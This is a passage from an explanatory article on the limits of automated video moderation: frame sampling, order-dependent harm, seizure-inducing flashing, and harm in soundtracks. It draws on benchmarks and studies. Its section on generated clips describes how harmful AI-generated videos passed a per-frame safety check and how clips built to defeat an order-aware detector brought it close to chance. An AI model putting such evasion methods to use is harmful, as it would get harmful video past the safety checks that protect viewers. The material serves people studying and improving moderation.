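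The team tested 19 existing models, giving each a transcript and 12 frames from moments when the image changed markedly. The table compares the best of these models with the annotators and with three versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Percentage correct | Observable Evidence | Clip-Internal Meaning | Beyond-Clip Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 98.9 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 97.5 |
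| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 84.6 | 65.8 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.3 | 63.7 | 48.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 93.5 | 83.0 | 64.8 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with BCR | 96.7 | 86.4 | 70.1 | 84.4 |

All 19 models did best on questions that relied on visible or audible evidence and worst on those that needed outside knowledge. The annotators already knew the benchmark's rules, so their scores are a demanding standard.

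Boundary-Constrained Reasoning (BCR) is the team's own method. The model first predicts whether the video contains enough information to answer the question, and selects the relevant frames and parts of the transcript. If the question needs outside knowledge, the software retrieves three notes from a bank of 3,316. The model works out what it can establish from the video alone, then chooses an answer.

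BCR raised the base model's average from 61.7% to 84.4%, but most of this gain came from ordinary fine-tuning on the benchmark's training questions, which alone raised the average to 80.5%. Removing retrieval from the full method lowered the average by only 1.7 points, though the drop was 3.3 points on questions that needed outside knowledge. The retrieved notes also came from the benchmark's own training material, and a platform could not count on having such well-matched notes for a new kind of harm.

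HarmVideoBench does not separately measure harm that appears only when several frames are taken together. A question about a video's meaning may require several frames, but it may equally depend on one frame and its caption, or on the speech. The benchmark also contains no harmless videos, so it cannot measure how often a system flags them by mistake. Measuring this kind of harm separately would require videos whose frames people judge harmless one at a time but harmful together, even in shuffled order, along with similar videos whose frames people judge harmless even when seen together.

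The questions that need outside knowledge pose a separate problem, because the missing information is not in any frame. Veiled threats can pose the same problem. Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* lists a local risk of imminent violence and a report from the person targeted among its examples of contextual signals, and neither has to appear in the video.

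## Harm carried by the order of frames or by movement

Suppose a silent video shows a small child struggling in a swimming pool, then a man with both hands on the child, and finally the child standing on the edge. In that order, the frames show a rescue. Played backwards, they show a man putting a child into deep water. A per-frame checker receives the same pictures in both cases.

*Order-dependent harm* is harm that a viewer sees in a video but not in the same frames rearranged. A moderator can look for it with a *shuffle test*, in which some people judge the original video and others judge its frames in random order. The harm depends on order if only the first group objects. If both groups object, as they would to the title cards that threaten Sam, the harm does not depend on order.

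Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019), in *Only Time Can Tell*, tested how well people recognise everyday actions when a video's frames are shuffled. They used two research collections with 574 kinds of action in total and asked people to pick each action from a list of similar ones. They then selected 50 kinds for which order mattered most, mainly those where shuffling cut accuracy by more than 40 percentage points in one collection or 60 in the other. People could still recognise many shuffled actions, but they found it hard to tell a sneeze from a yawn, or one style of skiing from another, because the faces, clothes and surroundings look much the same. The collections were not chosen for harmful content, so the result does not show what share of harmful uploads depends on order.

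Shuffling frames also creates apparent movement that was not in the original video, because viewers automatically connect successive frames into motion. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues avoided this by showing successive frames alternately on the left and right halves of the screen, which turned each video into a slide show.

### Why order-blind checks cannot separate a video from its shuffle

When a checker scores every frame, the maximum rule must give a video and its shuffle the same verdict. The proof takes four steps:

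1. A per-frame checker bases each score on one frame alone, so a frame keeps its score wherever it moves.
2. Shuffling adds and removes nothing, so the shuffled video has the same list of scores in a different order.
3. The highest number in a list does not depend on the order of the list, so both videos have the same maximum.
4. Both videos face the same threshold, so the checker either flags both or passes both.

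Some video models combine the frames before they calculate a score. They turn each frame f into a list of numbers ψ(f) that describes the picture, add the lists together, and calculate the score from the total:

g(f₁, …, fₙ) = Φ(ψ(f₁) + … + ψ(fₙ))

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the last step, Φ, receives the same input from a video and from a copy with its frames shuffled, and must return the same score. The same is true of an average, a maximum or any other *symmetric pooling*, meaning any way of combining frames that ignores their order. Making ψ and Φ larger or training them better does not change this.

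If all the frames of a video differ, this formula covers every order-blind model, however complicated its design. *Deep Sets* (2017) includes a proof that, when the possible elements are countable, every order-blind score on a set is a function of a sum of descriptions, one for each element. Digital images of a fixed size meet that condition.

A check that ignores frame order can flag a harmful video only if it also flags the same frames shuffled. Few people upload shuffled videos, so the false alarms that matter to a platform are on ordinary videos whose frames closely resemble those of a harmful one. To catch the video of the man putting the child into the pool, the check would also have to flag videos of someone lifting a child out of a pool to rescue them.

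The proof assumes that the checker scores every frame, so it does not strictly cover a sampled check. If the whole video is shuffled, a checker may pass the original and flag the shuffled version only because a harmful frame happened to move into a sampled position. Shuffling only the sampled frames leaves the maximum score unchanged.

The proof also does not cover a model that adds position information to its description of each frame, because the description changes when the frame's position changes. Such a model can use frame order but may make little use of it. The evidence on current video-language models is mixed. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) found no clear advantage from the true frame order in 38 of 41 comparisons, while in *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling the frames lowered three models' scores by between 2.4 and 7.9 percentage points.

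### Generated clips that passed a per-frame check

The proof does not show whether harmful videos with harmless frames occur in practice. *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, published in September 2026, looked for them among AI-generated clips. It used open-source parts to rebuild a common safety check for video generators. Each clip had 97 frames and lasted about four seconds. Q16, one of the image checkers in the VSG-Safe comparison, scored eight frames per clip under the maximum rule. This is about two frames per second, which matches the densest sampling documented by any of the commercial services.

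A video-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, judged whether the whole clip was harmful from the same eight frames, shown in order. The team then counted the clips that Qwen2.5-VL judged harmful but Q16 passed.

The team worked from 123 descriptions of harmful scenes. In 52, an action unfolds in stages that each look harmless. In the other 71, the danger comes from a link between harmless elements. The team generated 16 clips for each description, four from each of four ways of writing the prompt. Engineered prompts did not significantly outperform plain ones.

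Of the 1,968 clips, 107 passed Q16 although the judge found them harmful, and 102 of these came from the 52 action descriptions. The 107 clips are 5.4% of the total, but this is not a miss rate, because the total includes clips that turned out harmless.

The researchers next ran Q16 on all 97 frames of each of the 107 clips. It flagged 35 clips (32.7%). The original check had missed these because of sampling, even though it sampled a frame about every half second. The other 72 clips passed on every frame, so sampling more often would not have made Q16 flag them.

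Some of the 72 may not contain order-dependent harm. The study defines a safe frame as one that Q16 scores below its threshold, but Q16 may have missed harm that a person could see in a single frame. The team also showed a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL, individual frames from 29 clips saved from separate runs, in which every frame had also passed Q16. Qwen2.5-VL flagged seven of the 29 clips (24.1%).

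The true share may be higher, because the instruction made it hard for the model to flag a single image. For most clips, the model had to decide whether the image by itself showed "an unsafe action/theme that emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames", which, taken literally, no single image can show. The model might have flagged more images if it had been asked only whether each one was harmful.

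### Whether a video encoder or an order-aware detector does better

A *video-text encoder*, a model that measures how well a video matches a written description, may not solve the problem. The researchers tested one, X-CLIP, on 168 real clips of people performing actions, each shuffled eight times. The average match was 0.2429 for the original clips and 0.2430 for the shuffled ones.

X-CLIP's AUC was 0.499. In this test, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen original scores higher than a randomly chosen shuffle, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The proof does not cover X-CLIP, but in this test the encoder behaved as if it were order-blind.

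When the team used the judge as an order-aware detector, it separated harmful clips from their own shuffles with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for per-frame checking. On 64 saved clips, its average harm score was 0.68 for the original order, 0.51 for a random shuffle and 0.40 for the reverse order. Reversal keeps neighbouring frames together, so the low score for reversed clips shows that the judge was not reacting only to unrelated frames being placed side by side.

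The AUC of 0.74 is probably too favourable because the test is partly circular. The same model had selected the clips by classifying their ordered versions as harmful, so the test excluded any harmful clips it had classified as harmless. The harmless examples were shuffled clips, and the researchers did not measure how often the detector flags ordinary harmless uploads, which a platform needs to know. They also set no limit on false alarms. When they generated clips to defeat the detector, its AUC fell to 0.52, close to chance.

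The threshold for Q16 is another weak point. The team set it to flag 5% of harmless clips but used only 30 clips, so one or two high-scoring clips largely determined it. When they repeatedly redrew the 30 clips, the threshold ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. Depending on the threshold, between 27% and 62% of action descriptions led to at least one harmful clip that passed when a plain prompt was tried four times.

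The researchers also tested only their own reconstruction, not a live service. Their results show that this kind of check can pass harmful clips even when it scores every frame, but not how often this would happen on a real platform.

### How people judged the same clips

The strongest evidence in the study comes from 110 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. They rated the harm in 61 clips that had passed the check and 64 harmless clips from the same generator. Each person saw clips in only one form: the ordered video, a shuffled or reversed video, the eight stills that the judge had received, or a single frame. Ratings ran from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a rating above 50 as a decision to block.

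| What people saw | Passed clips that they blocked | Harmless clips that they blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered video | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| Single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

For 37 clips, the majority verdict on the ordered video differed from the verdict on the shuffled version. In 35 of these, the majority blocked the ordered video and passed the shuffled one. False movement may have made the shuffled videos harder to follow, since the researchers did not use the left-and-right display that Sevilla-Lara and colleagues devised. But false movement can't explain the similar result for reversed videos, which move as smoothly as the originals.

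The single frames help to separate sampling misses from order-dependent harm. People blocked 13.7% of the single frames from clips with a frame that a dense check would have flagged, compared with 5.4% from clips whose frames all passed Q16, which was about the same as for harmless clips. However, each clip was represented by only one frame, and another may have looked worse.

The wording of the question may have exaggerated these contrasts. Participants rated how strongly each clip showed a theme described in the same words the researchers had given the judge. For most clips, those words referred to harm that emerges only from the sequence. Someone who saw one frame, or an obviously scrambled video, could reasonably give a low rating even if the picture was disturbing.

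People were also more sensitive to frame order than the model. The model still judged 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, while only 11% were judged harmful by a majority of people. People's ratings distinguished the original clips from their shuffled versions with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the model's.

### When a few ordered frames are enough

A video normally shows both movement and the order of events, while a row of stills shows only the order. People who saw the eight stills blocked 59.8% of the harmful clips, compared with 70.6% for people who saw the full video. After the share of harmless clips that each group blocked is subtracted, the figure for the stills is about 84% of the figure for the full video. Most of the harm in these clips therefore depended on the order of events, which people could work out without seeing the movement between the stills.

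This is encouraging for moderators who work from a page of stills, as WebPurify's staff do, provided that the stills are in order and close enough together in time. The eight stills came from four seconds of video. Sampling one frame per second would yield about four stills from the same clip, and sampling one every ten seconds would yield at most one. People who saw a single frame blocked fewer than 10% of the clips.

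However, the study could not have found much harm that lies in fine movement alone. The judge had selected the clips using those same eight stills, so it would have passed over any clip whose harm was visible only between them. The result for stills applies to actions with recognisable stages, such as the beginning, middle and end of an accident.

Research on ordinary actions suggests the same. In *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026), people who watched videos filmed from the wearer's point of view coped well with moderate scrambling if the important visual details remained. The researchers concluded that a few informative frames are often enough to recognise repetitive actions. But *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?* (2021) describes short clips that people can recognise in full,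 but in which they can identify neither the object nor the action once a single frame is removed.

In other cases, the stills contain almost nothing. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues cite the psychologist Gunnar Johansson's experiments with points of light attached to a person's joints. A still shows scattered dots, but when the dots move, viewers see a person performing an action.

In *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) used 451 videos in which every frame looks like random noise. A word or shape appears only because some of the noise moves differently from the rest. People identified the content with 98% accuracy, while every video-language model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero. These are laboratory videos, so they do not show how often real uploads carry content this way.

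### Flashing that can trigger seizures

The harm from flashing lies in change over time. In 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which large areas of the screen alternated between red and blue 12 times a second, so a still from that sequence is just a red or blue picture. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* gives the length of the sequence as six seconds. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) reports that 685 children went to hospital after the broadcast.

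About one person in 4,000 has *photosensitive epilepsy*, a condition in which flashing lights or certain patterns can set off seizures. Some people learn they have it only when a video causes their first seizure. Sensitivity is most common at 10 to 30 flashes per second, according to *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials*, although some patients react to rates as low as two or as high as 60.

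The main web accessibility threshold for flashing is three flashes in any one-second period. *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold (Level A)*, from the web standards body W3C, defines a flash as a pair of opposite changes in brightness, such as from dark to bright and back. A change counts if it is at least 10% of the maximum brightness and the darker picture is below 80% of that maximum.

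Content that flashes faster can still pass if the flashing covers no more than a quarter of any part of the screen that spans ten degrees of the viewer's vision. Ten degrees is roughly the central area, where people are most susceptible. A separate rule covers saturated red flashes, which are more dangerous than flashes of other colours.

The threshold lowers the risk without removing it. Jordan and Vanderheiden cite experiments with a bright flashing lamp in which 3% of photosensitive patients reacted at three flashes per second and 11% at five. They also found that keeping to the flash-rate limit appears to protect more people than keeping to either the brightness or the area limit.

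In parts of the UK, deliberately using flashing images to hurt someone with epilepsy is a specific crime. The campaign for the law began after online trolls targeted a fundraiser by Zach, an eight-year-old boy with epilepsy. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the trolls flooded the Epilepsy Society's profile with images meant to cause seizures. Zach was unharmed, but other people with epilepsy reported seizures.

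Section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* makes it an offence to send flashing images electronically with intent to harm a person with epilepsy. The sender must know or suspect that such a person might see them, or this must be reasonably foreseeable. A separate offence covers showing the images to someone on a device. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 31 January 2024.

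Unlike W3C's threshold, the legal definition doesn't give a number of flashes. It covers any images that carry a risk of causing a seizure in somebody with photosensitive epilepsy. It also depends on intent, which a flash detector can't measure. Concert footage may flash dangerously even though the person who posted it meant no harm. For the sending offence, the Act does not treat the internet service that carries a message as its sender.

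### Why one frame per second cannot measure flashing

Suppose a checker sampled one frame per second from the six-second *Pokémon* sequence. Under the coverage formula, it would be certain to receive frames from the sequence, because the sequence is longer than the sampling interval. But if the colours alternated exactly 12 times a second, each sampled frame would fall at the same point in the cycle. The checker would receive about six frames, all red or all blue, that looked like a screen that never changed.

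This is *aliasing*, in which a fast change looks like a slow one, or like no change at all, because the samples are too far apart. Film can make a wheel appear to turn backwards for the same reason. Under the *sampling theorem*, identifying a regular variation reliably requires sampling at more than twice its frequency. Sampling one frame per second can therefore reliably measure only variations slower than one flash every two seconds.

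A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the brightness at time t, in seconds, is m + a × cos(2πft), where m is the average brightness, a is the size of the variation and f is the number of flashes per second. A checker that samples once a second sees this only at t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At those times, adding any whole number to f adds complete turns to the angle and leaves the cosine unchanged:

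cos(2π(f + k)t) = cos(2πft), for whole numbers k and t

A video with twelve flashes per second therefore produces the same sampled frames as one with three flashes per second, or none. At 12.1 flashes per second, the sampled frames match those of a gentle fade that repeats every ten seconds. In either case, no classifier can tell the videos apart using only the sampled frames.

Even when flashing is irregular, a service that samples two frames per second cannot determine whether it exceeds the W3C limit. The limit allows three flashes in a second, so a checker has to detect more than six changes between bright and dark within that time. Seven changes require at least eight frames, and the service would receive only two or three. Those might include a bright frame and a dark one, which would show that the brightness had changed but not how often.

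According to the sampling theorem, detecting three steady flashes per second requires sampling more than six frames per second, and detecting 12 requires more than 24. These minimums apply to smooth variations, but real flashes are often abrupt and may last only a single frame, so the safe choice is to examine every frame. No higher rate is necessary, because each flash needs at least one bright frame and one dark frame, which limits a video at 30 frames per second to 15 flashes per second.

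Examining every frame is necessary but not enough if the checker then applies the maximum rule. One second of video might have 15 bright frames and 15 dark ones. If all the bright frames come first, the brightness changes once. If bright and dark frames alternate, it changes 29 times, which amounts to more than 14 flashes. Both versions have the same maximum because they contain the same frames.

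This harm depends on order, but a random shuffle is a poor test for it. Shuffling those 30 frames still leaves an average of 15 brightness changes, or seven and a half flashes, which is more than twice the limit. To show that the order causes the harm, a moderator has to compare the flashing version with one that groups similar frames together. For other kinds of order-dependent harm, too, a shuffle that people find harmful shows only that this one arrangement is harmful, and another might not be.

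### How flash detectors work

A flash detector calculates the brightness of each part of the picture in every frame and follows how it rises and falls over time, so it does not need to recognise what the video shows. When a rise and a fall are both large enough, it counts them as one flash. It then adds up the areas that flash together and checks whether any one-second period contains more than three flashes over too large an area. It does a similar calculation for saturated red.

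The detector needs to store enough frames to cover a full second. Jordan and Vanderheiden describe a real-time system that stored only eight frames, just over a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second, and could therefore miss flashes with irregular timing. At high frame rates, a change that once took place between two frames may be spread over several. A detector that compares only neighbouring frames can then miss the change because each step is too small to count. The researchers proposed treating any change completed within 66 milliseconds as a single transition.

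Automatic tools save much of the work of checking a video frame by frame, which can take a person 30 to 60 minutes for one minute of potentially dangerous footage. The Harding Flash and Pattern Analyzer, a commercial tool, has been available to broadcasters and game companies since 2001. PEAT, a free tool from the University of Maryland, checks web content. Apple and the games company Electronic Arts released open-source detectors in 2023, but neither company's detector strictly follows any of the international standards.

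Other tools act on the video itself. The browser extension described in *Flikcer* (2021) removes frames to reduce flashing. It offers three settings because removing more frames makes a video safer but leaves less of it to watch. TikTok screens uploads automatically and lets users skip the ones it flags. Apple's devices can dim flashing on the viewer's screen, which also helps with videos a platform never checked.

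The result also depends on which guideline a detector applies. Most guidelines set the area limit at a quarter of the screen, which was reasonable for a television across the room. But on a 19-inch monitor at a typical distance, the area experts consider hazardous is only about 1/38 of the screen. Jordan and Vanderheiden estimated the risk from flashing that just met each area limit, at maximum brightness and the most dangerous rate. Of the people who would react if the entire monitor flashed, about 57% would still be at risk under the quarter-screen limit, compared with about 16% under W3C's.

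Dangerous flashing can reach an audience even with clear limits and specialised tools. Jordan and Vanderheiden reviewed decisions by Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, from 2005 to 2021. They found 30 broadcasts that exceeded its flashing limits, and in 80% of them the first complaint came from viewers.

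## Harm carried by the soundtrack

A moderation system that checks only images can't detect harm that is only in the soundtrack, even if it examines every frame in order. Suppose a one-minute video shows a cat asleep on a windowsill while a voice gives a neighbour's address and urges listeners to burn the house down. If birdsong replaced the voice, every frame would stay the same. The system would therefore give both versions the same result, whether it checked six frames or all 1,800.

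The same reasoning gives the miss rate. Let q be the checker's false-alarm rate on harmless videos. If videos with harmful soundtracks look just like harmless ones, the checker flags both kinds equally often. It then catches a share q of the harmful videos, all by accident, and passes the rest:

miss rate = 1 − q

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the check misses 95% of these videos. Under the maximum rule, sampling more frames may lower the miss rate a little, but only by raising the false-alarm rate by the same amount, because each video gets more chances of a mistakenly high score. The check often does better on real videos because the pictures offer a clue, such as an extremist flag or the face of a known speaker.

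### Speech, other sounds, and sounds paired with pictures

The simplest case is harmful speech over harmless pictures. The threat to the neighbour is one example. The clip from the children's videos on YouTube, in which a man gave instructions for self-harm without holding a real weapon, mostly fits here too.

Sound can also be harmful without speech, as when a microphone picks up screams from another room or gunfire off camera. *SNIFR* (2025), which describes a detector for videos harmful to children, lists alarming sound effects and suggestive tones among the useful signals. The detector did better with sound and pictures together than with either alone. Chants and songs contain words, but a crowd or a melody can make the words hard to recognise.

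In the third case, the harm comes from pairing a sound and a picture that are each harmless alone. A narrator's description of how vermin spread would suit a nature film, but it dehumanises people when played over footage of families arriving at a refugee centre. Music can also cause this kind of harm, as when someone sets footage of a murder victim's funeral to a circus tune.

Wang and colleagues also built a set of 2,983 generated videos to study harm that arises from combining sound and picture. Viewers judged 98% of the harmful videos they saw in full to be harmful. A separate group received the parts in isolation and judged only 4% harmful, about the same as for the harmless videos. The team designed each part to seem innocent, so the results show that such harm is possible and that people recognise it, but they don't measure how common it is. The researchers also found 50 real examples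 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

A moderator can tell whether the harm comes from the images, the sound or the combination by playing the video muted, then with the screen covered, and then with both picture and sound. If only the last version is harmful, the harm comes from the combination.

### What a transcript keeps and what it loses

The usual remedy is to turn the soundtrack into text with speech-recognition software, then use a text classifier to score it for threats, hate and other forbidden content. This lets a platform reuse the tools it already has for comments and captions. The recogniser also normally processes the whole soundtrack, so it does not skip a two-second threat the way frame sampling can skip a two-second stabbing.

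Services do not always take even this step. Cloudinary says its video rules sample frames throughout a video and "in some cases the audio". Customers can choose from five kinds of rule, three of which use only the pictures or the text on screen. The other two use a transcript, one to check what people say and the other to check whether it matches the file's description. A customer who chooses only visual rules gets no check of the sound, and none of the five kinds is designed to detect a scream or a gunshot.

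A transcript keeps the words but not how people said them. "I'll see you tomorrow" can be a friendly goodbye or a threat, depending on the voice. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, describe two kinds of error from their work on moderation at TikTok. A transcript-based system can pass a harmful video because the evidence was in a sound that the speech recogniser did not write down. It can also flag a harmless video because of risky words that the speaker's tone and the pictures would have explained.

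When two people speak at once, the speech recogniser may miss one person's words or merge their sentences. A plain transcript also does not record who said what. If one person in a quarrel makes a threat and the other repeats it in disbelief, the transcript may appear to contain two threats or none.

Accuracy also varies greatly between languages. The standard measure is the *word error rate*, which is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number actually spoken. (For some languages, researchers count characters instead.) Ye and colleagues tested their own model and two public ones on 18 languages, including these five:

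| Language | TikTok team's model | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 4.7% | 14.8% | 9.8% |
| English | 6.5% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| Filipino | 18.3% | 67.1% | 21.9% |
| Turkish | 20.4% | 76.0% | 16.5% |
| Arabic | 45.5% | 70.3% | 22.1% |

Suppose that a threat depends on three words and that errors on them are independent. The TikTok team's model would have about a 0.953³, or 87%, chance of transcribing all three correctly in Italian, and a 0.545³, or 16%, chance in Arabic. These figures are rough because the error rate also counts added words, and a classifier can sometimes work out a threat from the remaining words. All three models are small, and a platform may use a more accurate one. But the model with the lowest average error of the three had twice Gemma's error rate in Arabic, so an average over many languages is a poor guide to accuracy in any one of them.

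More training data may not close these gaps. Ye and colleagues warn that the filters used to clean speech data tend to discard noisy recordings and minority languages, which are often the data a moderation system most needs. If the filters remove every example of some kind, giving more weight to the remaining examples cannot replace what was lost.

A plain transcript also loses timing. Suppose a video shows a rubbish lorry and then a family on their doorstep, and a narrator says, "Time to clear out the trash." The narrator is describing the lorry if the line comes during the first shot, but calling the family trash if it comes during the second. The words and pictures are the same in both versions, so a checker needs the time of each word and frame to tell them apart.

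### Pictures, sound and transcripts compared on the same videos

For several years, researchers compared these inputs mainly on two small collections of hateful videos. HateMM has 431 hateful and 652 non-hateful videos. The English part of MultiHateClip has 1,000 videos, of which people labelled 82 hateful, 256 offensive and 662 neither, according to *Multimodal Hate Detection Using Dual-Stream Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Because so few are hateful, researchers commonly merge the hateful and offensive labels. A newer collection, DeHate, has 2,120 hateful and 4,568 non-hateful videos, according to *CLARA* (2026).

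In tests on hateful videos, the transcript is usually the best single input. *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (2025) reports an F1 score of 78.6% on HateMM from text alone, compared with 80.3% from sound and pictures together and 84.8% from all three. Without the pictures, a model called MO-Hate outperformed one called BCD1. The researchers attribute this to MO-Hate ignoring many harmless pictures and concentrating on the hateful sound.

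*MM-HSD* (2025), which describes another detector of hateful videos, also found the transcript most useful. Adding the sound itself to the transcript raised the score by 0.7 points, less than the typical 2.4-point variation between training runs.

Li and colleagues tested classifiers on a broader collection of short videos, which includes superstition, violence, sexual content and harmful social values as well as discrimination. Ten trained annotators labelled 3,190 of the videos harmful and 3,920 harmless, with three independent labels for each video. A classifier that used only the transcript labelled 78.9% of the test videos correctly, compared with 68.1% for one that used only pictures and 65.3% for one that used only sound. Labelling every video harmless would have scored 55%.

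That comparison partly reflects the quality of the tools. BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, processed the transcripts, while the sound classifier used a compact numerical summary of the soundtrack's frequencies. The selection of videos also favoured transcripts, because annotators flagged videos with poor or missing sound for removal, whereas a platform cannot exclude such uploads.

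In the largest test, Ye and colleagues drew two sets of samples from three months of real traffic, which included videos and live streams in over 100 languages. One set had about 45,500 samples, 12% of which broke rules on sexual content, and the other had 117,403, 8% of which broke rules on violence. At least three people labelled each sample. The researchers first gave a model each sample's transcript and some contextual information, then kept that information but replaced the transcript with the sound itself.

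They measured the result by *PR-AUC*, a score between 0 and 1 that summarises how many flagged items are truly harmful as the threshold changes. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of harmful items, here 0.12 and 0.08. The table shows their results beside the others, but scores in different rows are comparable only if they come from the same source and the same set of videos.

| Source and measure | Transcript alone | Changed input | New score |
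|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, accuracy | 78.9% | sound, pictures and on-screen text added | 79.7% |
| *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection*, F1 | 78.6% | sound and pictures added | 84.8% |
| *MM-HSD*, average F1 of both classes | 81.6% | sound added | 82.3% |
| *MM-HSD*, average F1 of both classes | 81.6% | sound, pictures and on-screen text added | 84.6% |
| Ye and colleagues, sexual content, PR-AUC | 0.447 | sound in place of transcript | 0.554 |
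| Ye and colleagues, violence, PR-AUC | 0.559 | sound in place of transcript | 0.580 |

The first row gives the result of running MM-HSD's design on the collection that Li and colleagues built.

For sexual content on TikTok, analyzing the audio directly was clearly better than using a transcript. For violence, the gain was small and the margins of error overlapped widely. Part of the improvement came from retraining. Changing only the input, without retraining the main model, raised the score by 0.041 for sexual content and 0.003 for violence. Retraining the whole model added another 0.066 and 0.018.

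Ye and colleagues caution that their test cannot distinguish between the possible causes. The model may have used moans, tone of voice or background noise, or it may have avoided errors that the recogniser made in some of those 100 languages. It may also have learned the platform's rules better during retraining.

### When users reuse a hateful sound

On TikTok and Instagram, a user can take the sound from an existing post or a music library and put it over new pictures. One harmful recording can therefore appear in thousands of videos that look nothing alike.

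In June 2024, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, searched TikTok for the names of al-Qaeda and Islamic State leaders. Ayad (2024) reports in *The ‘original sounds’ of terrorist leaders* that the search found 55 videos of their speeches, and that another 230 videos reused the sound. One user put a speech by the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi over baby photos, and another used it for a film of his children at a playground. About 28% of the accounts that reused the speeches showed no other sign of supporting either group, and some users may not have known who was speaking.

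A per-frame checker would have no reason to flag the baby photos, so the platform has to recognise the sound. Removing the original post is not enough. By early July, 12 of the 55 originals were gone, but every video that reused their sound was still online.

The largest recent count comes from *Profiting from Hate Music* (Purohit, Tavishi and Meer, 2026), a study of Hindu nationalist pop songs that attack Muslims and Christians in India. The researchers searched for common terms in English and Hindi, followed accounts that used such music, and judged the songs against each platform's own rules. They found 103 songs that broke Meta's rules in the library it offers for Reels, Instagram's short videos. Users had made over 5.9 million Reels with these songs. Forty-six of the songs encouraged violence and were used in nearly 1.4 million of the Reels, while the other 57 were abusive or dehumanising.

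Purohit and colleagues counted uses of these songs but did not judge individual Reels, so the count may include some that criticise a song or use a part without the worst lyrics. The count also leaves out any songs the researchers did not find. Each song appeared in about 57,000 Reels on average, so a correct decision about one song would affect far more videos than a decision about one post.

The platforms rarely removed songs even when users reported them. In October 2025 the researchers reported 225 songs to YouTube, Spotify, Apple Music and Meta, and 207 of them (92%) were still available in May 2026. This is evidence of how the companies respond to reports, not of whether their software had recognised the songs.

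Geboers and Bösch (2025), in *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, come closer to comparing how a platform treats text and sound. They collected TikTok posts that used a German song with lyrics about killing immigrants. About three months later, 86% of all the posts were still online, compared with 59% of those that also expressed hate in a caption or in text over the video. Because the 86% includes this second group, posts with hate only in the sound must have stayed online more often than that.

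This is consistent with a system that detects written hate more readily than sung hate, but does not prove that TikTok's system does so. The researchers could not distinguish posts that TikTok removed from posts that users deleted. People who write hateful captions may also break other rules and lose their accounts for that reason. TikTok may have recognised the song even in posts that stayed up, since it can keep a post out of its recommendations without removing it.

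### Whether a transcript is enough

The case for relying on transcripts is strongest when harmful speech plays over harmless pictures. A competent speech recogniser would have given a text classifier the neighbour's address and the call to burn the house down, and the results on hateful videos show that words can provide much of the evidence. The main exceptions are speech in languages the recogniser handles poorly and threats that only the tone reveals.

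*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) also supports the cheaper approach. It compared four models on 300 videos that native speakers had labelled in France, Italy and Sweden. Gemini 2.5 Flash with eight sampled frames and text gave the best result, at half the cost of uploading the whole video. Even so, its agreement with the human labels was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result is a reason to test whether a full upload is worth its price, but it doesn't show that soundtracks contain no further useful information, because a model can receive sound and use it poorly.

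Transcripts, like sampled frames, miss harmful sound that contains no speech. A scream and a silence can both produce an empty transcript, so a text classifier must give them the same score. Geboers and Bösch found TikTok posts that played only the wordless introduction of another racist song, and listeners who knew it supplied the words themselves. A speech recogniser has nothing to transcribe in these posts, and even a model that analyses the music would have to identify the song.

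Better speech recognition does not solve this. Ye and colleagues trained two versions of their model with the same total budget, one with a training mix that emphasised transcription and the other with more weight on recognising non-speech sounds and answering questions about recordings. The second version made more transcription errors in the 18-language test (29.9% compared with 20.3%) but was better at moderation, with a PR-AUC of 0.565 instead of 0.459 for sexual content and 0.580 instead of 0.517 for violence. A low word error rate is therefore weak evidence that a system can recognise harm in sound. Both versions received the sound directly, so the result does not mean that a transcript-based check would work better with a worse transcript.

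When the harm comes from pairing sound with a picture, it matters how the platform combines its checks. Many could score the pictures and the transcript separately and flag the video if either score is high enough. For a picture score p, a transcript score s and a threshold t, that rule is:

max(p, s) > t

This rule fails on the narrator who talks about vermin over pictures of refugees, because p and s are both low. The problem is the same as with the four title cards, except that the parts are now a sentence and a picture. A model that processes the transcript and frames together could catch this example if its input also shows which words accompany which pictures. It would still miss the circus tune at the funeral, because the tune is not in the transcript.

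Even a model that receives both the pictures and the sound may not connect the two. Wang and colleagues tested such models on their paired videos, and the models consistently failed, although they often judged each part correctly on its own.

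## What video-language models receive from an uploaded video

A video-language model can process pictures, sound and text together, so it could in principle connect the circus tune with the funeral. But software first converts the video file into *tokens*, the small units of data that a language model processes, and the model can't recover anything that this conversion discards. A text token is a word or part of a word, and a visual token is a list of numbers that describes part of a picture.

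### From the file to the answer

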